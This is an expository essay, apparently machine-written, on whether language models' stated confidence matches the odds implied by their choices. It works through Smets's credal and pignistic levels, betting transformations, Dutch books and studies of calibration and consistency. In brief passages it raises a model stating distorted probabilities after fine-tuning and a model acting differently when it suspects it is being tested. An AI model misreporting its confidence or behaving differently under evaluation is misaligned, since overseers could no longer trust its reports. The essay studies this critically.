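# Credal and pignistic levels in AI self-reports: does a model's stated uncertainty match the odds implied by its actions?

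## Stated confidence, betting odds and the two levels of belief

A large language model can state its uncertainty as a percentage when asked, for example, whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a piece of code will run. The same model also makes choices that ought to depend on that percentage, such as whether to recommend a test or submit the code. Its stated percentage and its choices are both evidence of how likely it takes something to be, and the two can be inconsistent.

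*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that says an event is 60% likely and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Suppose the bet gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it does not. If the event has probability p, the average gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points, which is positive whenever p is above 1/3. At 60% the average gain is 0.8 points, while refusing gains nothing. An agent that cares only about its average winnings should therefore accept. If it refuses, it is acting as though the probability were below 1/3.

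The 60% is the model's stated confidence, the probability or verbal rating it gives when asked how likely something is. "Below 1/3" is the implied probability, the value or range of values that would make the choice the best one, given an assumption about the chooser's preferences.

In the theory of Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher who worked on the mathematics of uncertainty, an agent can properly have both a belief and a separate betting probability, so a model's stated confidence and its betting odds could both be its real opinion. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013), a paper from the end of the 1980s that went online much later, distinguishes two levels. At the credal level, an agent holds, combines and revises beliefs without having a decision to make. At the pignistic level (from *pignus*, Latin for a bet), it turns those beliefs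 into ordinary probabilities so that it can decide. Smets accepted the standard argument that coherent betting requires probabilities, but thought it applied only when there is really a decision to make. Until then, beliefs can take a looser form, such as a belief function, which measures how far the evidence supports each set of possibilities. The values it gives a claim and its negation may sum to less than 1. If the beliefs are already probabilities, the two levels give the same values.

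The theory describes an ideally rational agent. The agent can be a person, but Smets (2013), in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, also allows "a piece of equipment, a computer program, a sensor".

The most direct way to apply the two levels to language models is to treat the report as a measure of the credal level and the choice as a measure of the pignistic level. Smolin and Wilder do not describe it this way, and neither do most people who run experiments on these models. The mapping is an outside interpretation, and it could be wrong because a reported percentage already has the form of an ordinary probability, which in Smets's scheme belongs to the pignistic level. Reporting is also a behavior, and training shapes it like any other.

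There is also some direct evidence against the mapping. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then gave them a choice they had not been told about, to commit to the answer or withdraw it. Across four models and two question sets, confidence ratings in words predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a readiness to stand behind an answer more than a belief formed with no decision in view.

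Even if the mapping is right, it does not justify refusing the bet. Suppose the credal support for the event is 60%. Smets's rule for forming betting probabilities shares out any uncommitted belief, which can raise that figure but not lower it. The betting probability is therefore at least 60%, so it can't be below 1/3.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, and the results differ. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods in three families. Four rely on asking the model how confident it is, ten use the probabilities it assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words), and thirteen compare repeated answers. Sixteen of the 27 need access to the model's internal states, so they do not work on closed commercial models. Kumaran points out that for many widely deployed models, asking the model is the only method available.

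Asking a model for its confidence is simple. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its earlier answer, then has it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) through "Better than even" (50 to 60%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Other prompts ask for a number from 0 to 100, with or without some step-by-step reasoning first.

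A model's stated confidence depends on more than the question. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) posed the same 250 trivia questions to several commercial models in different role-plays, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect trying to dispel suspicion. The match between confidence and accuracy varied drastically from one role to another. A person under interrogation might adjust their answers too, and we wouldn't treat those answers as a reliable measure of what the person believes.

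The second family, token-probability confidence, uses the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes, rather than a confidence stated in its reply. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36, or 0.6. This score mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording, because a model may put nearly all its probability on one fact but spread it over several phrasings. A cleaner version confines the judgment to one token. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) has the model choose between "A. True" and "B. False" for a proposed answer and uses the probability of A as the confidence score.

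Sampling estimates confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how many answers agree. If 12 of 20 agree, the confidence is 0.6. This measures how stable the answer is, but a model with a misconception can give the same wrong answer every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two models. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers repeated the mistake. The other made eight errors, and the same happened in two. These counts are small, but they are enough to show that agreement among samples is not a substitute for evidence.

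All three methods can give a confidence of 0.6 for the same answer while measuring different things. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) use all three in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* because, they note, the field has no consensus on which is best. Any gap between a model's confidence and its choices is therefore relative to the method used to measure its confidence.

### From payoffs to thresholds

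Inferring a probability from a choice requires a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility, where utility means whatever the agent values. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible result by that result's probability and adds these up, then chooses the option with the highest total. Risk neutrality is the further assumption that utility rises in proportion to points or money, so a 50% chance of 10 points is worth the same as 5 points for certain.

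With both assumptions in place, the opening example generalizes. Let a bet gain r points if the event happens and lose 1 if it does not, with 0 for refusing. The agent should accept when

pr − (1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > 1/(r + 1).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which an agent takes an action and below which it does not. Smolin and Wilder use bets with r equal to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A single choice shows only whether the implied probability is above or below one threshold, but several choices can narrow it to a range. For example, an agent that accepts at r = 4 and refuses at r = 2 is acting on a probability between 20% and 33.3%.

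Many experiments replace the bet with a quiz. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstention (declining to answer, or withholding an answer already formed) scores 0. Now p is the probability that the answer is right, and answering is worthwhile when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L).

This is the same calculation in different units, because staking L to win 1 is a bet with r = 1/L. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this scoring with penalties of up to 100, at which point an agent should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. Most benchmarks have no penalty, so the threshold is zero and guessing is always worth it.

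The formula also runs backwards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling models a confidence target t in the prompt and charging t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A target of 50% goes with a penalty of 1, and 90% with a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Both thresholds assume that the agent is risk neutral. An agent that really believes the event is 60% likely could still refuse the opening bet if losing a point mattered to it more than three times as much as winning one.

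### Calibration and consistency

Most research on model confidence is about calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid: if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Belief-action consistency is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its own choices, whether or not either is accurate. It can therefore be checked without knowing the right answers, which calibration requires, but the check needs the model's choices and something like the threshold formulas above.

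Four hypothetical models illustrate how stated confidence can differ from the odds implied by a model's actions. Each faces 100 questions with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, so the threshold for answering is 75% confidence. Each model's best guess is correct on 60 of the questions.

| Model | Stated confidence on every question | Choice | Calibrated? | Consistent? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
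| A | 60% | abstains throughout | yes | yes | 0 |
| B | 60% | answers everything | yes | no | −60 |
| C | 90% | answers everything | no | yes | −60 |
| D | 90% | abstains throughout | no | no | 0 |

B and C lose the same number of points but need different fixes. B's estimates are fine but it doesn't act on them, while C acts sensibly on estimates that are far too high. D has both faults and still scores as well as A, so a good score doesn't prove that a model's estimates are accurate or that it acts on them.

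C has real counterparts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts for coding tasks, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, so a risk-neutral model should accept when it puts its chance of success above 50%. Every model was overconfident, but the models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the success rates they had predicted, once the analysis allowed for some risk aversion.

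Pal and colleagues examined whether calibration and consistency go together in seven models across three settings: betting on forecasts, deciding whether to use a search tool, and defending an answer against a user who disputes it. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.17, and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69 depending on the setting and on how they measured confidence. These correlations are rough because each is based on at most seven models, but they don't support using calibration as a substitute for checking consistency.

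Pal and colleagues also compare the methods of measuring confidence. Asking and sampling were about equally well calibrated, with average errors of 0.127 and 0.117, but sampling was much more consistent with behavior (0.614 against 0.361, on a scale from −1 to 1). Some of the difference in consistency may come from the tasks, because they used asking in the betting and search experiments and sampling only in the experiment with the disputing user.

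How much it matters that a model's actions don't match its stated confidence depends on who makes the decision. Suppose a hospital's software sends an answer to a doctor whenever the model's stated confidence is below 80%. The software makes the decision, so an inconsistent model can still be useful if its stated confidence is calibrated. Wang and colleagues took the confidence that ten models reported on very hard exam questions and used the threshold formula to decide when to answer. Under high penalties, this scored better than the model's own decisions in all ten cases.

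The hospital has to be careful how it words the question. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same fixed answers using differently worded but equivalent prompts, 4% to 9% of decisions at an 80% cutoff flipped.

Reported confidence plays a different role when the model itself decides what to do. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt, with no outside rule making the decision. A model working as an agent makes such choices all the time, and the person overseeing it reads its reported confidence as an explanation of what it did or a forecast of what it will do next.

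Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent might be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it might be treating questions as a burden on the patient. These problems need different fixes, and a developer could use the agent's reported confidence to tell them apart only if it reflects what drives the agent's decision. Yamin and colleagues warn that it may not, because fine-tuning could teach a model to state distorted probabilities.

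## Smets's model: how beliefs become betting probabilities

Smets called his theory the transferable belief model. Smets and Kennes (1994) set it out at length in *The Transferable Belief Model*, and Smets (2000) gave a shorter account in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*. The main alternative is the Bayesian view that a rational agent's beliefs are always ordinary probabilities. A Bayesian agent revises its beliefs by conditioning, which means dropping the possibilities that new evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1.

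### Belief as mass on sets

The model starts with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. The agent divides one unit of belief into portions, called masses, and assigns each to a single possibility or to a set of them. A mass on a set supports the claim that the truth is in that set, but nothing more specific.

The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that guarantee it. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it, which is the most support the claim could have if later evidence favored it.

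In one of Smets's examples, a witness testifies that a murderer is male. The judge considers the witness 70% reliable and has no prior opinion about the murderer's sex. A Bayesian judge reasons that the murderer is certainly male if the witness is reliable and has a 50% chance of being male otherwise, so the probability of "male" is 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Smets's judge puts a mass of 0.7 on {male} and the remaining 0.3 on {male, female}, because testimony from an unreliable witness is no evidence either way. The belief in "male" is then 0.7 and the belief in "not male" is 0, while their plausibilities are 1 and 0.3. Smets thinks the Bayesian's extra 0.15 would be relevant only if someone had picked the murderer at random from a population that was half male.

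When the agent learns that some possibilities are false, each mass moves to whatever is left of its set. This transfer gives the model its name. Suppose the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, so the 0.7 is assigned to {Phil, Tom}. If Phil turns out to be innocent, the whole 0.7 moves to Tom.

An agent that knows nothing puts all its mass on the full list. Smets defends this with an example of three sheets of paper, A, B and C. Each has an unknown proposition on it, and exactly one of the propositions is true. By symmetry, each sheet should get the same degree of belief, α. Smets adds that the agent has no more reason to believe C than "A or B", so "A or B" should also get α. But belief in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the beliefs in A and B, which is 2α, so α must be 0. No probability function can satisfy these conditions, because the probabilities of A, B and C must sum to 1. A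 Bayesian would reject the premise that C and "A or B" deserve equal belief, since "A or B" covers two of the three sheets.

To combine independent pieces of evidence, the agent uses the statistician Arthur Dempster's rule, multiplying their masses and putting each product on the overlap of the two sets. Suppose another witness, 60% reliable, says that the murderer is a woman. Then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 goes to {male}, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 goes to {female}, and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 stays on {male, female}. The remaining 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 goes to the empty set, because {male} and {female} don't overlap. Smets leaves it there as a measure of how far the witnesses conflict.

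### From masses to odds

To bet, the agent divides each mass equally among the possibilities in its set. Smets calls this the pignistic transformation. With no mass on the empty set, the betting probability of a possibility x is

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|,

where the sum runs over every set A that contains x, m(A) is the mass on A, and |A| is the number of possibilities in A.

With the single witness, half of the uncommitted 0.3 goes to "male", which gives 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, the same as the Bayesian figure. The two judges would therefore accept the same bets on the murderer's sex, although they disagree about how strongly the testimony supports "male".

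If some mass has landed on the empty set, the shares no longer sum to 1, so the agent divides them by what is left:

BetP(x) = [Σ m(A) / |A|] / (1 − m(∅)).

With the two conflicting witnesses, "male" gets (0.28 + 0.06) / 0.58, or about 0.59, and "female" gets about 0.41.

Why equal shares? Smets's argument is about a host with two friends, G and J, who will toss a fair coin to decide which of them visits tonight. The host can buy only one drink: coke, wine or beer. He could work out betting probabilities for each friend and average them. Or he could average his beliefs about the two friends, which gives him beliefs about "the visitor", and work out betting probabilities from those. It is the same decision either way, so Smets requires the two routes to agree. If T is the rule that turns beliefs into betting probabilities, then for any weight α between 0 and 1,

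T(α·bel₁ + (1 − α)·bel₂) = α·T(bel₁) + (1 − α)·T(bel₂).

This is the linearity requirement. Smets also requires that relabeling the possibilities not change the odds and that impossible events get probability zero. Only the equal-shares formula meets all three conditions.

For example, suppose the host is certain that G wants coke and has no idea what J wants. The betting probability of coke is 1 for G and 1/3 for J, and the average is 2/3. If he pools his beliefs first, he has a mass of 0.5 on coke and 0.5 on the set of all three drinks. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5/3, which is also 2/3.

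Smets (2005) argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must also accept linearity. The host's example makes this plausible. Before the toss, the expected utility of buying coke is the average of its expected utility if G comes and its expected utility if J comes. If pooling the beliefs led to a different probability, the value of buying coke would depend on the order of his calculations.

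The argument assumes expected utility, which some decision theorists reject when the probabilities are themselves unknown. The equal shares come from the relabeling requirement rather than from linearity. That requirement amounts to treating possibilities alike when the evidence doesn't distinguish them, which is also how Bayesians often choose their starting probabilities.

### Different beliefs behind the same odds

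A laboratory has rolled one die many thousands of times and found that each face comes up equally often. Nobody has tested a second die, which could be loaded toward any face. The agent puts a mass of 1/6 on each face of the tested die. For the untested die, it puts all its mass on the set of six faces.

| | Belief in a six | Plausibility of a six | Betting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested die | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
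| Untested die | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |

The odds are identical, so an observer who sees only the odds can't tell which die the agent has in mind. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, note more generally that many belief functions lead to the same betting rates, and that the rates don't show whether uncertainty comes from randomness or from a lack of information. They suggest that an observer should attribute to the agent the least committed beliefs that fit its odds. For even odds on six faces, that means total ignorance. This rule keeps the observer cautious, but it isn't evidence of what the agent believes, since the agent may have tested the die.

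Smets's rule also requires the agent to be indifferent between the dice. A person who dislikes ambiguity (not knowing the probabilities) might reasonably pay more for a bet on the tested one. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) objects that Smets's rule has no parameter for this attitude. An agent that refuses an even-odds bet on the untested die may therefore be expressing something about its beliefs that the pignistic transformation loses by averaging.

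### Peter, Paul and Mary

New evidence can reveal a difference that the odds don't show. Smets and Kennes illustrate this with another murder case. Big Boss has three potential killers, Peter, Paul and Mary. He rolls a die and chooses a woman if the number is even and a man if it is odd. The judge knows this, but not how Big Boss would choose between Peter and Paul, and therefore puts a mass of 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}. The betting probabilities are 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 for each of the men.

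The judge then learns that Peter has a perfect alibi. (In the story, Peter goes to the police station if and only if Big Boss doesn't pick him, so having the alibi and being innocent come to the same thing.) There are two ways to take this into account:

- **Revise the beliefs, then form new odds.** All that remains of {Peter, Paul} is Paul, so the whole mass of 0.5 moves to him. Mary and Paul are now at 1/2 each.
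- **Condition the earlier odds.** Peter's 1/4 drops out, and the judge rescales the 1/2 and 1/4 that are left. Mary is now at 2/3 and Paul at 1/3.

Smets and Kennes use both calculations, for different bets. Mary's probability is 2/3 if the judge bets before hearing about the alibi, with the bet cancelled if Peter did it, and 1/2 if the judge bets afterwards. A Bayesian judge who initially considered the two men equally likely to be guilty would use 2/3 for both bets.

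A Bayesian treats Peter's 1/4 as a belief about Peter, which his innocence removes, whereas Smets uses it only for betting. In Smets's model, no evidence had divided the 0.5 between the men, so clearing Peter does not weaken the claim that a man did it.

Revision can separate the two levels when a single bet can't, because any coherent set of odds could come from an agent whose beliefs are those probabilities. Two agents that offer the same odds before the alibi can offer different odds after it if one revises a belief function and the other revises a probability.

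It is less clear that 1/2 is a sensible answer. Voorbraak (2013), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, discusses a version of the case in which a coin replaces the die, and prefers a different method: keep every probability function that fits the evidence and condition each of them. Let λ be the chance that Big Boss would choose Paul if he needed a man. Given that Peter is innocent, the probability that Mary did it is

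0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5λ).

This is 1/2 if he would certainly choose Paul, 2/3 if he would toss a coin, and 1 if he would certainly choose Peter. Voorbraak's answer is the whole range from 1/2 to 1. Peter's alibi is some evidence against a male killer, and its strength depends on how likely Peter was to be chosen.

Smets's answer, 1/2, is the bottom of that range. Voorbraak imagines that the judge, having heard about the alibi, reads a reliable report that Big Boss tosses a fair coin to choose between the two men. The judge must then add the report to the original evidence before taking account of the alibi, which makes Mary's probability 2/3. No report about how Big Boss chooses could bring her probability below 1/2, and nearly any report would raise it. A judge who knows this has little reason to bet at 1/2 before reading the report.

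Smets and Kennes would reply that λ doesn't exist. They replace the die with a pack of cards in which red means Mary and black means a man. No black card has Paul's name on it, so it makes no sense to ask how many of them mean Paul. That is true of the cards, but Big Boss still had to choose between the two men somehow, and the alibi is evidence about that choice.

The same rule of revision gives a strange result in the three prisoners puzzle. One of three prisoners, a, b and c, has been chosen at random to be pardoned, and a jailer truthfully tells a that b will be executed. If the jailer picks at random between naming b and naming c when a is to be pardoned, a's chance of a pardon is still 1/3. *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013) points out that Dempster's rule gives 1/2 without any assumption about how the jailer picks. Conditioning every probability function that fits the story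 gives a range from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the jailer picks, so Smets's answer is at the top of the range here instead of the bottom.

An agent that says 1/2 after Peter's alibi might therefore be revising a belief function, as Smets recommends, or it might have forgotten to consider how Peter was ruled out. Anyone using the case to test for two levels would have to show that the agent hadn't made this mistake.

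### Losing money over time

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose it money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, with the idea that degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability because an agent whose degrees of belief break those laws is open to a Dutch book. The argument doesn't count against Smets's model at any single moment, because the agent's betting probabilities obey the laws of probability whatever it believes.

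The situation changes when an agent bets over time. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, citing Paul Teller's 1973 work, describes a result about agents that fix in advance how they will respond to new evidence. If such an agent uses any rule other than conditioning, a bookmaker who knows the rule can arrange bets that guarantee the agent a loss.

Peter's alibi can be turned into an example. Before anyone knows whether Peter has an alibi, a bookmaker sells the judge two tickets at the judge's own odds:

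- For $16, a ticket that pays $24 if Mary is the killer, with a full refund if the killer is Peter. The price is fair because Mary's probability is 2/3 if it isn't Peter.
- For $3, a ticket that pays $4 if the killer is not Peter. The price is fair because that has a probability of 3/4.

If Peter is the killer, the judge gets the $16 back and loses the $3. If Peter has an alibi, the judge makes $1 on the $4 ticket. But the judge now puts Mary's probability at 1/2, so the $24 ticket is worth $12, and the bookmaker buys it back at that price, leaving the judge with a $4 loss on Mary. The total loss is $3 in both cases.

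Smets and Kennes answer that a fact is either known or unknown, and once known, it is known for every bet, so nobody may combine bets that treat Peter's innocence as open with bets that treat it as settled. This doesn't seem to answer the example, because each trade relies only on what the judge knew at the time, at a price the judge thought was fair. The judge could avoid the loss by looking ahead and refusing the $16 ticket, but would then not be acting on the odds that Smets's rule gives for that kind of bet.

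Parsons, in a list of corrections to a book, recalls that he had discussed a Dutch book Paul Snow constructed against the pignistic transformation, and that Smets then wrote to say a 1993 paper had already described and solved the problem. Smets's annotated list of his publications, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, describes that paper as solving the problem of making decisions over time. Zhou and Feng, in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors* (2015), cite Snow and still think that separating betting from believing leaves the model open to Dutch books.

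### The odds depend on how the possibilities are divided

Smets describes a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, one means circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other means circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so his betting probabilities are 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. On the next page he reads that C is in C1 exactly when D is in D1.

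A Bayesian guard now has to change at least one of the two numbers, since they are probabilities of the same thing, but Smets's guard changes neither. His beliefs in C1 and D1 were both 0 from the start, so they already agree. His odds differ because he formed them on different lists of possibilities, and they reflect only how many items were on each list.

A bookmaker could try to exploit this by selling the guard a $1 bet on C1 for $0.45 and a $1 bet on "D2 or D3" for $0.60. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the guard would pay $1.05 for a certain $1. Smets and Kennes discuss a parallel case and reply that an agent has to settle on a single list, called the betting frame, before it accepts any bets. Once the guard knows that C1 and D1 are equivalent, he will refuse one of the two bets. This is a better answer than the one they give about bets over time, because a bookmaker who sold both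 bets before the guard turned the page would be profiting from extra information, and no theory of belief protects against that.

The guard still has to choose the list. Smets advises including one item for each thing a person could bet on separately. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of the field, calls the choice "a critical design issue, which is often overlooked". *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* raises another objection, that a poor choice can even make an agent prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse.

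An agent can choose the worse of two options if it averages over distinct payoffs instead of states. Suppose it knows nothing about which of three states is true. Option F pays 0, 10 or 10 points in the three states, and option G pays 0, 9 or 10, so F is at least as good in every state. If the agent averages over the distinct payoffs, F gets 5 (the average of 0 and 10) and G gets 6.3 (the average of 0, 9 and 10), so it chooses G. If it averages over the states, F gets 6.7 and G still gets 6.3, so it chooses F.

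Zhou and Feng propose a repair that adds ordinary prior probabilities to the model. They keep the original masses for belief and, for decisions, weight each mass by the prior probability of its set. Betting probabilities from the weighted masses need not depend on the choice of list. The drawback is that the agent needs a prior, and much of the appeal of belief functions was that they didn't require one in cases of ignorance.

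An agent's betting probability for a claim depends on the list it bets on. Smets and Kennes cite Nic Wilson's result that if the agent's beliefs stay fixed and it bets on every possible list, these probabilities cover the range from the claim's belief to its plausibility. Belief is therefore the lowest betting probability the claim could receive. This connects belief to behavior, although no single bet can reveal the agent's belief.

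### Other ways to form the odds

Other methods besides the pignistic transformation also convert beliefs into probabilities. The plausibility transformation divides the plausibility of each single possibility by the sum of those plausibilities. The intersection probability, the subject of *The intersection probability* (2022), sets the probability of each single possibility the same fraction of the way from its belief to its plausibility, with the fraction chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

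Suppose the host has a mass of 0.4 on coke, 0.3 on {coke, wine} and 0.3 on all three drinks. The three rules give him different odds:

| Rule | Coke | Wine | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic transformation | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Intersection probability | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Plausibility transformation | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% |

*The intersection probability* proves that its rule agrees with Smets's whenever the masses lie only on single possibilities and on sets of one other size. A yes-or-no question always meets this condition, so the two rules can differ only when there are more than two possibilities. The plausibility transformation can differ from both even on a yes-or-no question. With the single murder witness, it gives "male" a probability of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, while the others give 0.85.

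The plausibility transformation has the advantage of fitting with Dempster's rule. An agent gets the same answer whether it combines its evidence and then forms odds, or forms odds and then combines them. Before Peter's alibi, all three suspects have a plausibility of 0.5, so each has a betting probability of 1/3. Conditioning these probabilities on Peter's innocence gives Mary 1/2. Revising the beliefs first also gives her 1/2, so the bookmaker's trick with the tickets fails.

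But under the plausibility transformation, the judge has to start by giving Mary only 1/3, even though Big Boss rolled a fair die and she is the killer on half of its faces. The transformation also breaks linearity. When the host is sure about G and knows nothing about J, it gives coke 1/2 if he pools his beliefs first, but 2/3 if he averages the betting probabilities for the two friends. Smets's rule gets the first bet right but has trouble after new evidence, which the plausibility transformation handles.

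Even if an agent has a belief function and we know its odds exactly, inferring its beliefs from those odds requires knowing or assuming which rule it used to turn beliefs into odds.

### The Bayesian case for a single level

A Bayesian avoids these problems by using one set of probabilities for both believing and betting, and revising it by conditioning. The Bayesian then doesn't have to choose a rule for converting beliefs into betting odds, and the bookmaker can't exploit a mismatch between the odds before and after the alibi.

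A Bayesian can explain what a degree of belief of 0.7 means by pointing to the bets it would justify. Shafer (1981), whose 1976 book founded the theory of belief functions, acknowledged that many critics welcomed the theory but were troubled that it lacked a behavioral interpretation. Smets later defined degrees of belief through betting as well, but his definition needed bets on several lists of possibilities.

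Perhaps the strongest argument for two levels is that one probability can't distinguish ignorance from known randomness. Bayesians reply that an agent also has probabilities for what it would think after further evidence, and these do distinguish the two dice. If the tested die shows a six, the probability of a six on the next roll stays at 1/6, but if the untested die shows a six, the probability should rise. For an agent that starts by treating all possible loadings as equally likely, the new probability is 2/7.

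There is also a Bayesian objection to how Smets handles evidence. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, points out that a belief function doesn't condition on parts of the evidence that have no specified probabilities. In the murder example, nobody has specified how often an unreliable witness would say "male". The Bayesian figure of 0.85 assumes that this happens half the time. If an unreliable witness would always say "male", the testimony is weaker evidence of reliability, and the probability that the murderer is male falls to 0.77. If an unreliable witness would say it only one time in ten, the probability rises to 0.96. Smets's judge has a belief of 0.7 that the murderer is male in all three cases.

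Smets could answer that the judge doesn't know how unreliable witnesses talk, and that 0.7 is the part of the conclusion that doesn't depend on how they talk. That is a fair description of the number, which measures how much the evidence supports a claim without relying on guesses. This is useful even to someone who would rather bet as a Bayesian. But the Bayesians have the stronger argument about how to bet after new evidence, because Smets's rule can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss.

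### What one percentage leaves out

A model's stated percentage, such as a 60% chance that a patient has kidney disease, has the form of a betting probability, so it cannot represent uncommitted belief.

For a yes-or-no claim, Smets's betting probability is the midpoint between belief and plausibility. A figure of 60% could therefore stand for any of these states, among others:

| Belief | Plausibility | Uncommitted | Betting probability |
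|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

In the top row, the model might have good statistics on patients like this one. In the bottom row, it has one weak piece of evidence for the disease and none against it. A doctor would want to know which case applies, because another test is likely to be far more informative in the bottom row. The doctor can't tell from the 60%, and asking the model for a more precise percentage wouldn't help.

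A report of a credal state would need at least two numbers for a yes-or-no claim, a belief and a plausibility. The model could equally give the support for the claim and the support against it, as long as it could leave part of the total unassigned. Questions with more possible answers need more numbers. With three possible diagnoses, a full report takes up to six, one for each diagnosis and one for each pair. Experiments are needed to find out whether models can give such reports meaningfully.

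In Smets's terms, a study that checks a model's single stated percentage against its choice is comparing two betting probabilities. If they disagree, Smets's distinction between belief and betting can't excuse the mismatch, because the model was never asked for a belief in his sense.

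## What choices can reveal about belief, and what they cannot

To check a model's stated percentage against its betting probability, an observer has to infer the betting probability from the model's choices, seeing only whether the model took a bet or turned it down. One influential view holds that a degree of belief is a disposition to bet, which makes the step from bet to belief look easy.

### Belief as a disposition to bet

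The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held the simplest version of this view. For him, a person's probability of rain tomorrow is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Someone whose price is 60 cents believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain.

Ramsey, writing a few years earlier, saw that money is a poor unit. An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people love or hate gambling. His solution was to measure utility first. Suppose a person prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, and a coin toss will decide which they get. If they don't mind which side of the coin goes with Rome, they must think the two sides equally likely. Any prize they value exactly as much as this gamble then lies halfway between Oslo and Rome in utility, and further gambles fill in the rest of the scale. Now suppose the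 person is indifferent between getting b for certain and a gamble that gives a if some claim is true and c if it is false. Their degree of belief in the claim is

p = [u(b) − u(c)] / [u(a) − u(c)],

where u is utility.

The American statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences alone. In 1954 he proved that an agent whose preferences over every conceivable act satisfy certain axioms chooses as though it maximized expected utility, using one probability function and one utility function.

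In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining degrees of belief by betting. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about which mountain stands across the valley but is indifferent among all outcomes. No bet attracts him, so on the betting view he has no degrees of belief, though he plainly does. They conclude that degree of belief is a basic concept, which betting helps us understand but does not define. The monk is a good reason to give up the definition, but bets could still measure belief in agents that do want something.

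*The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* discusses how betting can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. Suppose someone is 95% sure that they won't gamble this week. They would be foolish to pay anything for a ticket that pays out if they don't gamble, because buying the ticket is gambling. Language models could face a similar problem. A model might think its current conversation is unlikely to be an experiment, but an offer of points for correct bets is evidence that it is one.

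### One choice, two unknowns

Even when a bet doesn't affect whether the event happens, the choice to take it depends on both belief and preference. Suppose two agents each have $100 and believe an event is 60% likely. Each can bet the whole $100 on the event at even odds, ending up with either $200 or nothing.

- **The risk-neutral agent accepts.** The bet leaves it with 0.6 × $200 = $120 on average, which is more than $100.
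- **The risk-averse agent refuses.** It values money at its square root, so the bet is worth 0.6 × √200 = 8.5, while keeping the $100 is worth √100 = 10. It would accept only if the probability were above 71%.

An observer who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that the agent who refused puts the probability below 50%. A risk-neutral agent with a belief of 40% would also refuse, and the observer can't distinguish the two agents by this one choice.

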